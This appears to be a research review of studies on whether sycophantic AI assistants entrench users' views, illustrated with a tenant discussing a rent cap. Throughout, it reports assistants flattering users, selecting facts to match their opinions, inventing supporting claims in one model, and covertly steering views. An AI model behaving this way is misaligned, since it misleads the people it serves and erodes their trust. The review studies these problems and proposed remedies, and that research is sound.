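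The default chatbot's results were close to those of the chatbot that chose fitting triples. Batista and Griffiths call the two statistically equivalent, but their test allowed for a difference of up to 11.9 percentage points in discovery rates, which is twice the default chatbot's rate. People may also have dropped out selectively, since 16.1% of those who got random triples never gave a final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those who got fitting ones. If the people who left were mostly stumped, the 29.5% discovery rate for random triples is somewhat too high, but dropouts are unlikely to account for a fivefold difference.

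It is less clear how far the result applies to opinions. Batista and Griffiths point out that the task is abstract and low-stakes, and that political beliefs may be harder to shift. Also, a triple either fits a guess or doesn't, whereas a single reply about rent caps can include points on both sides.

### When every fact is true

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, modelled longer conversations, to explain how some users become nearly certain of outlandish beliefs. In their model, a claim such as "vaccines are safe" is true, and the user starts out 50% sure of it. Each round has four steps:

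1. The user says that the claim is true or that it is false, choosing in proportion to their current beliefs.
2. The assistant looks up two facts. Since the claim is true, each fact has a 60% chance of supporting it and a 40% chance of counting against it.
3. The assistant reports one fact. With probability π, it gives whatever report best supports what the user just said, making one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly.
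4. The user updates their beliefs as if the assistant always picked at random.

Each report multiplies the user's odds by 1.5 in one direction or the other (60% divided by 40%). A user who has heard 12 more reports against vaccines than for them is therefore over 99% sure of a falsehood. Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each of 11 values of π, and counted how many users ever became that sure of the falsehood. With an honest assistant (π = 0), hardly any did. With an always sycophantic one (π = 1), half did, because users learned nothing about vaccines and became certain of whichever view they happened to voice first. Even π = 0.1 produced clearly more of these cases than an honest assistant.

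Making the assistant truthful helped but didn't solve the problem, because a truthful sycophant can still choose which of its two facts to report. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, an honest assistant gives them a fact that points that way 40% of the time. The truthful sycophant does so 64% of the time, because it lacks such a fact only when both of its facts support vaccines (60% × 60% = 36%). If it is always sycophantic, users who are less than about 71% sure of the falsehood tend to drift back towards the truth, because they still say often enough that vaccines are safe and get facts to match. Users who are more sure than that tend to drift further from the truth.

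Chandra and colleagues also gave users full knowledge of how a sycophantic assistant chooses its reports, but not of how often it is sycophantic (π), which they had to work out during the conversation. The assistant misled these users much less often, but still more often than an honest assistant did when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. When π was higher, they noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the reports. A truthful sycophant misled them more often than one that made things up, probably because selected facts look more like honest reporting than inventions do.

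The remaining risk to informed users is small. When someone who reasons perfectly and has an accurate model of the assistant is 99% sure, they can't be wrong more than about 1% of the time, averaged over the levels of sycophancy they considered possible. Chandra and colleagues accept that the increase is slight in some cases, but argue that a small percentage of a billion users is still a lot of people.

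For a rough estimate of π in real assistants, they cite tests by Fanous and colleagues that put it between 50% and 70%. That may be too high, because Batista and Griffiths report that the same tests found sycophancy in 58.2% of cases, but that models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7%.

### Whether users take the evidence at face value

The models by Batista and Griffiths and by Chandra and colleagues predict that opposite guesses will grow further apart if users don't know the assistant is biased. Conlon and Schwardmann found the reverse with their standard chatbot. They think this is because users discount the sycophancy they expect.

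Suppose a fair summary of the evidence on rent caps has four arguments for and four against. The assistant adds two for whichever side the user favours, so supporters of a cap see six for and four against, and opponents see the reverse. Users who expect this ignore two arguments on their own side. This leaves both groups with the same balanced evidence, which moves them closer together. If the assistant starts adding four arguments and users still ignore only two, each group is left with two extra arguments for its own side.

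The transcripts fit the idea that people responded to information. Choices converged more when the chatbot gave a larger share of opposing arguments and more objective facts. In tasks with a right answer, they also converged more when the chatbot mentioned a number close to that answer. Convergence was unrelated to how long people spent chatting or how many questions the chatbot asked, although both should matter if people mainly changed their own minds by reflecting. These are correlations, since Conlon and Schwardmann didn't randomly assign the number of facts or questions. Still, they suggest that the chatbot's words contributed more to convergence than the users' own words did.

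Other evidence on whether users discount agreement is mixed. Chandra and colleagues cite several studies in which some people who noticed sycophancy became more sceptical, while others accepted it or liked it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes experiments in which people trusted a sycophantic assistant less if it was also very friendly, because so much agreement seemed inauthentic or manipulative. Users may therefore discount an assistant's agreement less when its tone is neutral than when it is very friendly.

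Greater sycophancy also doesn't always lead to more opinion change. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 200 people discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test, the version told to be objective agreed with users' stated views 54.8% of the time, the default version 71.7% and the most sycophantic version 89.5%. The rate of opinion change did not differ significantly between versions, but with only about 50 people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

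### Asking people to persuade themselves

If people are persuaded mostly by their own words, a chatbot should be able to change their minds by getting them to do the arguing. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested this in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025). They ran two preregistered experiments, one on immigration and one on politics in the classroom, with 3,681 Americans in total. GPT-4 tried to move each person away from their existing view with a general message, a message tailored to them, a six-turn argument, or a six-turn motivational interview.

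Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique that uses questions to draw out people's own reasons for change. The researchers told the chatbot to help people convince themselves and not to introduce new arguments. This was often the least effective method, although the researchers had expected it to work best. The other methods, and the interview in the classroom experiment, moved attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with people who read or chatted about board games. The interview had no significant effect on attitudes to immigration.

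This counts against self-persuasion as the main cause, especially since people were arguing against their own view, which is when the classic effects are largest. However, the experiments don't show how many opposing arguments people came up with during the interview, and someone who spent six turns defending their original view would have had little chance to persuade themselves of the opposing one. The interview did work in one of the two experiments, so a chatbot that mostly asks questions can change minds. But its questions may have hinted at the argument. When Argyle and colleagues had another model summarise what each chatbot was arguing, the summaries were much the same for all four methods.

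The most extensive evidence that information is what persuades people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults and 19 models that tried to persuade people on 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models' instructions and counted the checkable claims the models made.

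| Finding | Size |
|---|---|
| Opinion change when told only to be as persuasive as possible | 8.34 points out of 100 |
| Opinion change when told to use facts and evidence | 10.60 points |
| Opinion change associated with each additional claim | 0.30 points |
| Variation in persuasiveness that the number of claims explains | 44% (75% for models with their developers' own fine-tuning) |
| Extra opinion change when the model knew about the person | 0.43 points |

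One set of instructions told models to use deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging. Like the motivational interview, deep canvassing relies on people's own reflections. These instructions were less effective than simply telling models to be persuasive.

Knowing about the person had only a small benefit, even in a version where the model saw people's initial rating and a written explanation of it. If the assistant needed the tenant's reasons to choose effective facts, this information should have helped a lot. It seems an assistant mostly needs to know which side to argue for.

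Conversations changed opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message did. The difference could arise because people in conversations also write, but a conversation averaging seven turns also has room for more facts. Argyle and colleagues, however, found no clear advantage for conversation. In the first experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month, so the effects of information can last long enough for premise 5.

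These experiments differ from the tenant's situation because the models argued for an assigned position instead of agreeing with the user. Across all conditions, opinions moved by 9.4 points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the model's position. The effect on everyone else must have been smaller, and an agreeable assistant talks mostly to people who already agree with what it says.

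Research on conspiracy theories has a similar result. Costello and colleagues asked believers to explain why they believed in a theory, and then had a chatbot respond to their reasons. According to *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), the conversations weakened the beliefs when the chatbot presented counter-evidence, but had no effect when it tried to persuade without it. Writing down their reasons evidently didn't stop believers from being persuaded by evidence a few minutes later.

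### Sentences the user only partly wrote

The user's words are harder to separate from the assistant's when the assistant helps with the writing. The tenant might ask for help with a letter to the council, accept the assistant's sentence about families leaving the neighbourhood, and sign the letter. The argument came from the assistant, but the tenant has now presented it to the council.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 writing assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused, and they could accept or ignore its suggestions. The researchers had secretly set up the assistant to favour one side.

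People with an assistant that favoured social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that it was good, and an assistant that opposed it had a similar effect in the other direction. Laziness doesn't fully explain this, since people on average wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% unchanged from the assistant. The effect also persisted among those who spent four to six minutes on the task.

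Their attitudes shifted too. In a later survey, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant had a similar-sized effect (d = 0.19). Jakesch and colleagues doubt that new information explains all of this, because people's writing was slanted from the first sentence and didn't become more slanted as they read more suggestions. They suggest that people may partly have inferred their opinion from what they had written, as Bem proposed. But a persuasive first suggestion could also have slanted the rest of their writing.

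*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two later experiments by the same group, Williams-Ceci and colleagues, with 2,582 people. In the first, some people wrote about standardised testing with an assistant that favoured it, some read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone, and some wrote with no help. Attitudes moved nearly half a point on a five-point scale among those who used the assistant, or about 12 points on the tenant's scale, and moved less among those who read the list.

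This is some of the best evidence that the user's own writing matters, because both groups saw the assistant's arguments but only one wrote with them. But the suggestions appeared just as people were deciding what to say, and that timing alone may have given them more influence than a list. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested words. The suggestions may still have changed what those people wrote, or reading them may have been enough to shift their attitudes. People who refuse suggestions probably also differ from those who accept them.

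In the second experiment, the researchers measured attitudes to subjects such as fracking and the death penalty weeks before the writing task. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, even among people warned beforehand that it was biased. This doesn't fit well with the idea that users discount a bias they know about. One reason may be that a claim in a chatbot's reply is easier to discount than a phrase in one's own essay. About three-quarters of the assistant's users considered its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

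Both studies used an assistant biased towards a fixed side, and neither tested one that extended whatever view the user had begun to express. In the earlier study, Jakesch and colleagues noticed that GPT-3 extended the user's view if people argued strongly against its assigned side, and they added a second hidden instruction to stop it. An ordinary writing assistant has no such instruction, so it may well give the tenant more sentences in favour of the cap.

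### The missing experiment

No experiment has yet varied the user's words and the assistant's separately. A suitable experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to write out their reasons for a view they already hold. The other half would only rate how strongly they hold their view, then spend the same amount of time writing about something else. Each half would then be split into four groups that receive no reply, a neutral acknowledgement, agreement, or agreement with supporting facts, making eight groups in total.

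An assistant that has read someone's reasons can write a better reply, so the researchers could pair each person who gives reasons with someone on the same side who doesn't, and show both the same reply. They would measure extremity, clarity and correctness straight afterwards. A week later, everyone would read the same evidence against their view, such as the article about landlords selling up, and rate their view again.

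If people persuade themselves, those who wrote reasons should end up more entrenched whatever the assistant replies. If the assistant's evidence persuades them, only the groups that got facts should change, and writing should make no difference. If people need to feel that a listener shares the view they have just expressed, the assistant's agreement should have a larger effect on those who wrote reasons.

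Existing studies fill some of the groups approximately. None used quite this design, and the chatbot studies didn't control how fully people explained themselves.

| Reply | People explain their view | People only state a rating, guess or leaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | Frantzi and colleagues: recording a statement about feminism made views little or no more extreme | The no-chat groups in several experiments |
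| Neutral | Itzchakov and colleagues: attentive people who disagreed made views milder | No close match |
| Agreement | Rathje and colleagues: without facts, no difference in extremity from a questioning chatbot | Cheng and colleagues: people felt more in the right than after criticism |
| Agreement with facts | Rathje and colleagues: more extreme and more certain | Conlon and Schwardmann: more certain, but choices no further apart. Batista and Griffiths: more confident in mostly wrong guesses |

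The studies can't be combined directly, because they used different subjects, scales and comparison groups. The largest gap is in the second and third rows, where no study has compared a neutral or purely agreeable chatbot with no reply at all. The table also leaves out resistance, because none of these experiments measured it.

The experiment would be feasible. If writing reasons changes the effect of a reply by 0.2 standard deviations, an 80% chance of detecting that change would require about 780 people in each group, or roughly 6,300 in total. The research by Hackenburg and colleagues had more than ten times as many participants.

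A single session would probably still exaggerate what happens in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), researchers recruited 3,160 people to use a chatbot platform for eight weeks. Some had an ordinary chatbot, and others had one that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. The covert chatbot shifted attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations, while one openly persuasive conversation at the end shifted them by 0.36. But the covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to raise the subject, whereas the tenant brings up the rent cap unprompted. A longer version of the missing experiment would therefore need to recruit people who already discuss an opinion with an assistant and vary how it replies.

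## Assistant behaviours that could counteract the effect

Researchers who varied an assistant's replies over several weeks could test a different reply for each proposed mechanism of entrenchment.

| What might entrench the tenant | What the assistant could do about it |
|---|---|
| The tenant thinks only of reasons for the cap | Ask for the best reason against it |
| The assistant overstates the tenant's view, and the next message follows suit | Restate the view no more strongly than the tenant put it |
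| The assistant approves | Show that it has understood, without approving |
| The assistant supplies only supporting facts | Give the facts it would give to an opponent of the cap |
| The tenant keeps stating the same view | Point out when a conversation only restates an earlier one |

The evidence for these remedies is very uneven. Psychologists were testing the effect of asking people for reasons against their views decades before today's AI assistants existed, but the case for telling people that they are repeating themselves is still almost entirely theoretical.

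### Asking for reasons on the other side

If the tenant searches their memory only for reasons to support the cap, asking them for the best reason against it should make the search less one-sided. Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested this idea in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants were told to consider the opposite of what they thought, or were shown materials that made the opposite possibility more obvious. Others were told to be as fair and unbiased as possible. Considering the opposite corrected people's judgements more than the appeal to fairness did.

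If people already think they are being fair, an assistant that advises the tenant to keep an open mind gives them nothing specific to do. Asking "What would your sister say is wrong with the cap?" prompts the tenant to look for something they had left out.

However, these experiments were about biased judgement, which doesn't always make attitudes more extreme. In an earlier experiment by Lord and colleagues, people read two studies with opposite conclusions about capital punishment and then said their views had become more extreme. According to *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, later researchers got the same result when they asked people how much their views had changed, but not when they measured the change. If anything, the measured attitudes became milder. Considering the opposite might therefore help the tenant reach a fairer judgement of the article about landlords selling up, but still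 leave their support for the cap at 65.

Other researchers have tried the technique on anchoring, the tendency for a suggested number to pull people's own estimates towards it. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that a suggested value influenced experts less if they listed arguments against it. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, people who had seen a high anchor rated a supplier modestly lower on cost if they considered the opposite (5.75 against 6.21, d = 0.33), but not reliably lower on service.

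An assistant could also supply the opposing reason itself. *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation* (Siebert and Siebert, 2023) compared the two approaches among 251 people whose opinions rested on information that the researchers later retracted. Giving people counter-arguments had a very large effect in moving their opinions back towards where they started. Asking them to explain in writing why the opposite might be true had a medium effect and took them more time and effort. This fits the evidence that chatbots persuade mainly by giving information. The advantage may be smaller for a rent cap, because no single fact settles that question the way a retraction settles a false story. A compromise would be to ask the tenant for the best reason against the cap, then offer a better one if the answer is weak.

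An AI can moderate people's views by asking questions, even if it doesn't ask about the other side. *Beyond argumentation* reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 people, in which an AI model prompted participants to spell out the arguments for their own position. In the first, on gun regulation and mental health, people with extreme positions held milder views after talking to the questioning model than after writing a reflective paragraph, getting help with their grammar or discussing their emotions with an AI. *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes* (Braley, 2025) appears to be the registered plan for this experiment. Under that plan, the model was to ask open-ended questions without giving answers or opinions, and the paragraph writers were to write four or five sentences supporting their view.

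This comes closer than any other experiment to comparing a neutral chatbot with no reply, and its result fits poorly with premise 2. Both groups gave reasons for their own side, but the people who then had to answer questions about those reasons ended up with milder views. Analysis of the transcripts suggests that they had thought more about other perspectives, not that their arguments had improved. In the second experiment, on abortion, handguns and voter identification, people with extreme positions also became milder than those who got help with grammar, and they gave more money across party lines. The effects had only partly lasted a month later. A tenant at 65 isn't extreme, so their view might not change much.

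### Arguing with an AI, for either side

An assistant could invite the tenant to argue the whole case against the cap, rather than ask for one opposing reason. Zhu and colleagues' experiment, in which people defended their own view against a chatbot, also had people argue against their own view. Of the 527 participants, all Republicans or Democrats, 469 imagined meeting an outspoken acquaintance at a party, played by GPT-5.1. The chatbot opened with a provocative remark about a subject such as postal voting or oil drilling, and the participant had to take the other side. Some therefore defended their own opinion, while others argued against it as the chatbot defended what they really believed. The remaining 58 participants wrote an essay for or against their own view, without a chatbot. Two weeks later, 350 of the 527 returned to do the same task on a new subject.

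The table shows the results of the first session. Empathy here means how well people felt they understood the other side at that moment.

| Comparison | Opinion | Empathy |
|---|---|---|
| Arguing for one's own view: chatbot against essay | Moved further towards the other side with the chatbot (d = 0.43) | Higher with the chatbot (d = 0.74) |
| Arguing against one's own view: chatbot against essay | No greater movement with the chatbot | Lower with the chatbot (d = 0.53) |
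| With the chatbot: own view against opposite view | Moved further towards the other side when defending one's own view (d = 0.20) | Slightly higher when defending one's own view (p = 0.053) |

The most useful figure for premise 2 would be how far opinions moved among people who wrote an essay for their own side and got no answer. Zhu and colleagues' main text gives only the difference between this group and the people who argued with the chatbot. That difference, 0.43, could arise because the chatbot moved people towards the other side, because writing the essay moved the essay writers away from it, or both. The estimate is also very rough because so few people wrote essays. Its p-value of 0.017 implies a plausible range of about 0.1 to 0.8.

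Zhu and colleagues had expected arguing against one's own view to work better, as it has in classroom debates. They suggest that people stopped reconsidering because a knowledgeable, eloquent chatbot was defending their real opinion. If so, the chatbot acted much like an agreeable assistant that offers three supporting facts. An assistant that asks the tenant to make the sister's case should therefore help to build that case, or at least not argue against it. Chatbots that looked for common ground did better here than chatbots that tried to win, narrowing the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own side and towards opponents by 0.26 standard deviations more.

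Arguing against one's own view with the chatbot may have a delayed benefit. People who did so became slightly more inclined to take other people's perspectives in general over the two weeks between sessions (d = 0.17), but this result comes from an exploratory analysis with only ten essay writers for comparison. People who had defended their own view no longer felt warmer towards opponents by the start of the second session, although they were then rating opponents on a new subject.

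### Restating, acknowledging and remembering

Restating a view accurately takes an assistant almost no effort, and in the invented calculation about tuning it was enough to keep the tenant at 65. An accurate restatement includes the person's doubts, such as the one about small landlords. No experiment has tested whether people become more entrenched when a chatbot overstates their views, so accurate restatement may address a problem that doesn't exist, but it seems unlikely to do harm.

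Acknowledging a view without approving of it is more difficult. Cheng and colleagues found that people often take even neutral replies as approval, so the assistant may have to say outright that it isn't taking a side. But acknowledging a view doesn't seem to weaken any counter-arguments given with it, judging by the chatbots that Hruschka and Appel tested.

Repetition is the hardest mechanism to counter. The assistant could say, "You told me this on Tuesday, and I'm giving the same answer for the same reasons," which could stop the tenant from treating three approving replies as three separate opinions. But this requires a memory of the user, and in tests by Jain and colleagues, a stored profile made three of the five models more sycophantic. The reminder might also backfire. If people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour, as Bem proposed, a tenant told that they have defended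 the cap eight times this month may conclude that they feel very strongly about it.

### Keeping the user's opinion out of sight

Developers can stop an assistant from slanting its facts towards a user's opinion by removing that opinion from the message before the model answers. In a number puzzle by Batista and Griffiths, people did best with random examples, which were unrelated to their guesses. An assistant can't rely on random examples in a conversation about rent caps, but it can answer without seeing the user's opinion.

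*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), a study for the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models agree more with statements than with questions. It also tested whether turning a statement into a question would reduce the agreement. For example, "I believe couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds" became "Do couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds?" In one version, the same model wrote the question and answered it. In another, a separate model wrote the question and passed it on. A third group of replies came from models told to respond "without being sycophantic".

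Two AI models then graded each reply from 0 to 15 for agreement, flattery and similar faults. The table shows the odds of a reply scoring above any given level relative to ordinary replies, which are set at 1, converted from the published estimates.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Odds of a more sycophantic score |
|---|---|
| Answered as it stands | 1 |
| Answered "without being sycophantic" | 0.54 |
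| Turned into a question by the answering model | 0.38 |
| Turned into a question by a separate model | 0.19 |

The separate model probably helps because the answering model never learns what the user thinks. But part of the improvement may come from the grading. The graders looked for agreement with the user and replies that matched the user's preferences, and an answer to a plain question contains less of either. The test used 40 debatable questions about hobbies, relationships and health, with one message and one reply each. It did not cover politics or longer conversations.

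Users can do the same for themselves. The tenant could write "would a rent cap be fair?" instead of "I'm convinced a rent cap is fair". Just sounding less certain is less dependable. Dubois and colleagues found that models agreed least with plain statements, more with beliefs and most with convictions. But in *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, plain statements drew more sycophancy than either.

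Rewriting can also lose part of what the user said. "I think the cap is fair, but it might be hard on small landlords" could become "Is the cap fair?", which drops the doubt that a good listener would have repeated. Dubois and colleagues warn that automatic rewriting could subtly change what users mean. An assistant could avoid this by using the rewritten question to choose which facts to give, then restating the user's view from the original message.

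### Whether less sycophantic replies change what users believe

Developers can also train the model to be less sycophantic. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites work by Wei and colleagues that reduced sycophancy by training on synthetic data, which developers generate for the purpose. CHAI's *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) describes using a simple detector to find signs of sycophancy in a model's internal activity and penalising them during training. The penalty is meant to discourage behaviour that training on human feedback doesn't discourage enough.

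Better source material may also help. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) found that grounding reduced sycophancy on medical questions, in both single replies and longer conversations. Sycophancy also varied more between questions than between models. Models gave in on 16.6% of the questions about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8% to 5.5% in the other categories. A model with a low average rate of sycophancy could therefore still be very agreeable on a particular topic, such as rents.

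These tests scored what models wrote, not what users believed afterwards. A lower score matters for entrenchment only if people's views change with it, and experiments that measured people had mixed results. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the more and less agreeable chatbots did not differ significantly in how often they changed opinions. Rathje and colleagues found that their chatbots differed in their effect on how extreme people's views were only when the chatbots supplied facts. Extra sycophancy did make a difference in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, but it also made the chatbot's arguments more one-sided.

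These results suggest that developers who want to prevent entrenchment should worry more about which facts an assistant selects than about how warmly it agrees. A training method that removed flattery but did not change which facts the model selects would improve the model's score but might do little to help the tenant.

### Three replies to the tenant

Suppose the tenant writes, "I think the cap is fair on balance. Two of my neighbours have had to move because of rent rises. It might be hard on small landlords, though." The table gives three invented replies.

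| Reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Agreeing | "You're right that renters need strong protection. Rent rises break up communities, and a cap would let families stay close to their schools and jobs." |
| Contradicting | "I disagree. Rent caps discourage building and push landlords to sell, so people like your neighbours end up with fewer flats to choose from." |
| With the remedies | "You think the cap is fair on balance because your neighbours have had to leave, and you're unsure about small landlords. I'm not taking a side. Caps tend to help people who already rent to stay where they are. They can also lead some landlords to sell, which leaves fewer flats for people who are still looking. What do you think is the best reason against the cap?" |

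In the agreeing reply, the assistant turns "fair on balance" into a demand for strong protection and leaves out the small landlords. It then approves of this stronger view and adds the point about schools and jobs, which the tenant hadn't made. If the tenant mentions schools to the sister at dinner, that argument will have come from the assistant.

The contradicting reply would probably make the tenant's view milder, as chatbots that argue back usually do. Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, found that conversations with a persuasive AI reduced polarisation by 20 percentage points in one experiment, and that the effect lasted a month. But this reply is as one-sided as the agreeing one, and it doesn't address the tenant's doubt, which gave the assistant a chance to discuss the other side without arguing.

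The last reply repeats the tenant's view at its original strength, including the doubt. It gives a fact on each side, and the tenant's sister should get the same two facts if she asks about the cap from a landlord's point of view. With the agreeing or contradicting replies, she would get the opposite arguments from the tenant. The closing question asks the tenant to decide what the best reason against the cap is. The reply doesn't mention earlier conversations, because nobody has shown that such reminders help. Nobody has tested the whole combination either. Evidence supports some of the parts separately, but they might interfere with one another. For instance, the tenant may skip a question that comes after a complete answer.

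### How the remedies can fail

A model that has learned not to flatter may start to disagree without good reason. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on how models judged conflicts between the user and another party. Under most instructions, GPT-4.1 still favoured the user, by 2.5 to 6.6 units on a log-odds scale. When told not to be sycophantic, it favoured the other party by 5.9 units. The same instruction barely affected a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Developers can't be sure how this instruction will affect a model without testing it on that model.

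*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* points out that the usual tests can't show when a model has begun to lean against the user, because they score how far it gives way and treat zero as the best result. *AfriSyCo* (2026) mentions SycoBench-600, a benchmark that partly avoids this problem by measuring separately whether a model resists misleading pressure and whether it accepts genuine corrections. Constant disagreement also makes the assistant somewhat less credible. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, people trusted the chatbot less if it opposed everything they said. A tenant who learns that the assistant always objects can discount its objections, just as they could discount constant praise.

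False balance is harder to spot because it looks responsible. If the tenant correctly writes that local rents have risen faster than local wages, the assistant should confirm it rather than look for a reason to doubt it. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, list increased uncertainty as one reason why considering the opposite works. But more uncertainty helps only people who were too sure to begin with.

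Suppose a tenant is 80% sure of each of a hundred factual claims about housing, and an assistant that always raises the other side lowers their confidence in each to 60%. The table shows how this affects the tenant's average chance of winning under the scoring rule for the debaters' prize.

| | Still 80% sure | Now 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 60 of the 100 claims are true | 72% | 76% |
| 80 of the 100 claims are true | 84% | 80% |

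The assistant helps the overconfident tenant and harms the well-informed one by the same amount. To avoid this, it has to present the evidence in the proportions it finds. If eight good studies point one way and two point the other, a summary that cites one from each side misleads the reader, even though it treats supporters and opponents of the cap alike.

Questions can also steer people, and users may find this harder to notice than an argument. "What will happen to small landlords who can't cover their costs?" implies that some landlords won't be able to. In *Beyond argumentation*, people who answered the AI's questions felt as much in control as people in the other groups. The study takes this as a sign that the questions preserved their autonomy, but people who didn't notice any steering would give the same answer. Developers could check for steering by comparing the questions an assistant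 asks each side. If it asks the tenant about landlords who might sell, it should ask the sister about tenants who might have to leave.

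## Whether users want agreement, and what developers tell assistants to do

An assistant that asks a tenant for the best reason against a rent cap can help only if the tenant keeps using it, and a tenant who finds the question tiresome can open another assistant in seconds. What people say they want doesn't reliably predict which assistants they will like. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they expect of AI. But when researchers let people talk to different assistants, people usually rated the ones that took their side more highly.

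### How much agreement people choose

Rathje and colleagues found in the experiments for *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* that people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, and chose to talk to the agreeable ones. Cheng and colleagues asked people to rate how likely they were to bring similar questions to the same model again. The ratings were 13% higher after approval than after criticism, for both imagined and real conflicts. People also trusted the approving model's competence and morality 6% to 9% more. They described the approving and critical models as objective about equally often, so they don't seem to have knowingly preferred a biased one.

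Conlon and Schwardmann found what looks like the opposite. After each conversation about a decision, people rated how useful and enjoyable it was and said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later conversation. The researchers acted on one such choice for 1% of participants, so that answer could have consequences.

| Measure | Average | Effect of extra sycophancy | Effect of a newer model (GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-4o) |
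|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 3.52 | −0.07 | +0.18 |
| Enjoyment (1 to 5) | 3.51 | −0.03 | +0.12 |
| Wanting the same chatbot again | 65% | −1.5 points (could be chance) | +5.3 points |

Extra sycophancy had tiny effects, about a third as large as the effect of which model people talked to. The more sycophantic chatbot mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often, so people may have disliked getting less information rather than being praised. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude only that people don't want more sycophancy than they already get.

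The results are compatible because the teams made different comparisons. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that opposed the user. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a very agreeable chatbot with one that was already agreeable, and neither was instructed to oppose the user. Both results would follow if people's approval of an assistant rises as it goes from opposing them to agreeing as much as usual, and then levels off.

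*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, published in November 2026, covers both parts of that range in one experiment. It compared a default assistant with an objective one and two sycophantic ones. The objective assistant had instructions to judge claims on their merits but remain respectful. People still rated it below the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. They did not rate either sycophantic assistant reliably above the default. The experiment was small and could have missed a slight preference for extra flattery, but it clearly showed that people liked the objective assistant less than the default.

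The ratings had little relation to how reliable the assistants were. In a separate test, a simulated user kept insisting on a wrong answer. The objective assistant's final answers were right 81.9% of the time, the default's 59.6% and the most sycophantic one's 8.7%. People discussing a four-day working week had little chance to notice these differences, since the question has no correct answer that an assistant could abandon.

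A second experiment in the same study looked at help with writing. A new group of 198 people wrote two emails, one of them to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised them after getting feedback. Those with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those with the milder of the two sycophantic assistants. The final emails did not differ detectably in quality. On a task this easy, switching from the objective assistant to a more flattering one would apparently not have made a user's emails worse.

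### Whether people dislike the disagreement or the tone

The study can't show whether people disliked the objective assistant for disagreeing or for the way it disagreed. Cheng and colleagues' experiment with imagined conflicts gives some evidence, because some replies sounded like a close friend and others like a machine. The table, calculated from the published estimates, shows how much approval raised people's ratings with each tone.

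| Rating | Machine-like tone | Friendly tone |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of using the model again (1 to 7) | +0.83 | +0.26 |
| Trust in the model's morality (0 to 7) | +0.61 | About zero |

People who read friendly replies trusted the morality of the critical assistant about as much as that of the flattering one. If that holds more widely, developers could make assistants agree less without losing many users, as long as the assistants stayed friendly. But the difference between the two tones was barely statistically significant, and the participants were imagining someone else's quarrel.

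Cheng and colleagues worry that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to use their products. Conlon and Schwardmann are less worried, since their test of 102 models found no upward trend after 2024. They estimate a fall of 0.24 percentage points a year, which could be due to chance. Both may be right, because a developer gains little by making a default assistant more agreeable but could lose users by making it less agreeable. Sycophancy would then stay roughly where it is.

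People may also want different things on different subjects. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were keener to consult the chatbot about tasks with a correct answer and less keen to consult it about moral tasks. A tenant explaining why a rent cap is fair, for example, may care more about being agreed with than someone working out a tax bill, who wants the right number.

### What OpenAI tells its models

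After withdrawing the overly agreeable ChatGPT update of April 2025, OpenAI promised to steer its models away from sycophancy and give users more control. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* justified the added control on the grounds that one default could not suit 500 million weekly users. The two promises can conflict, since some users will use that control to ask for agreement.

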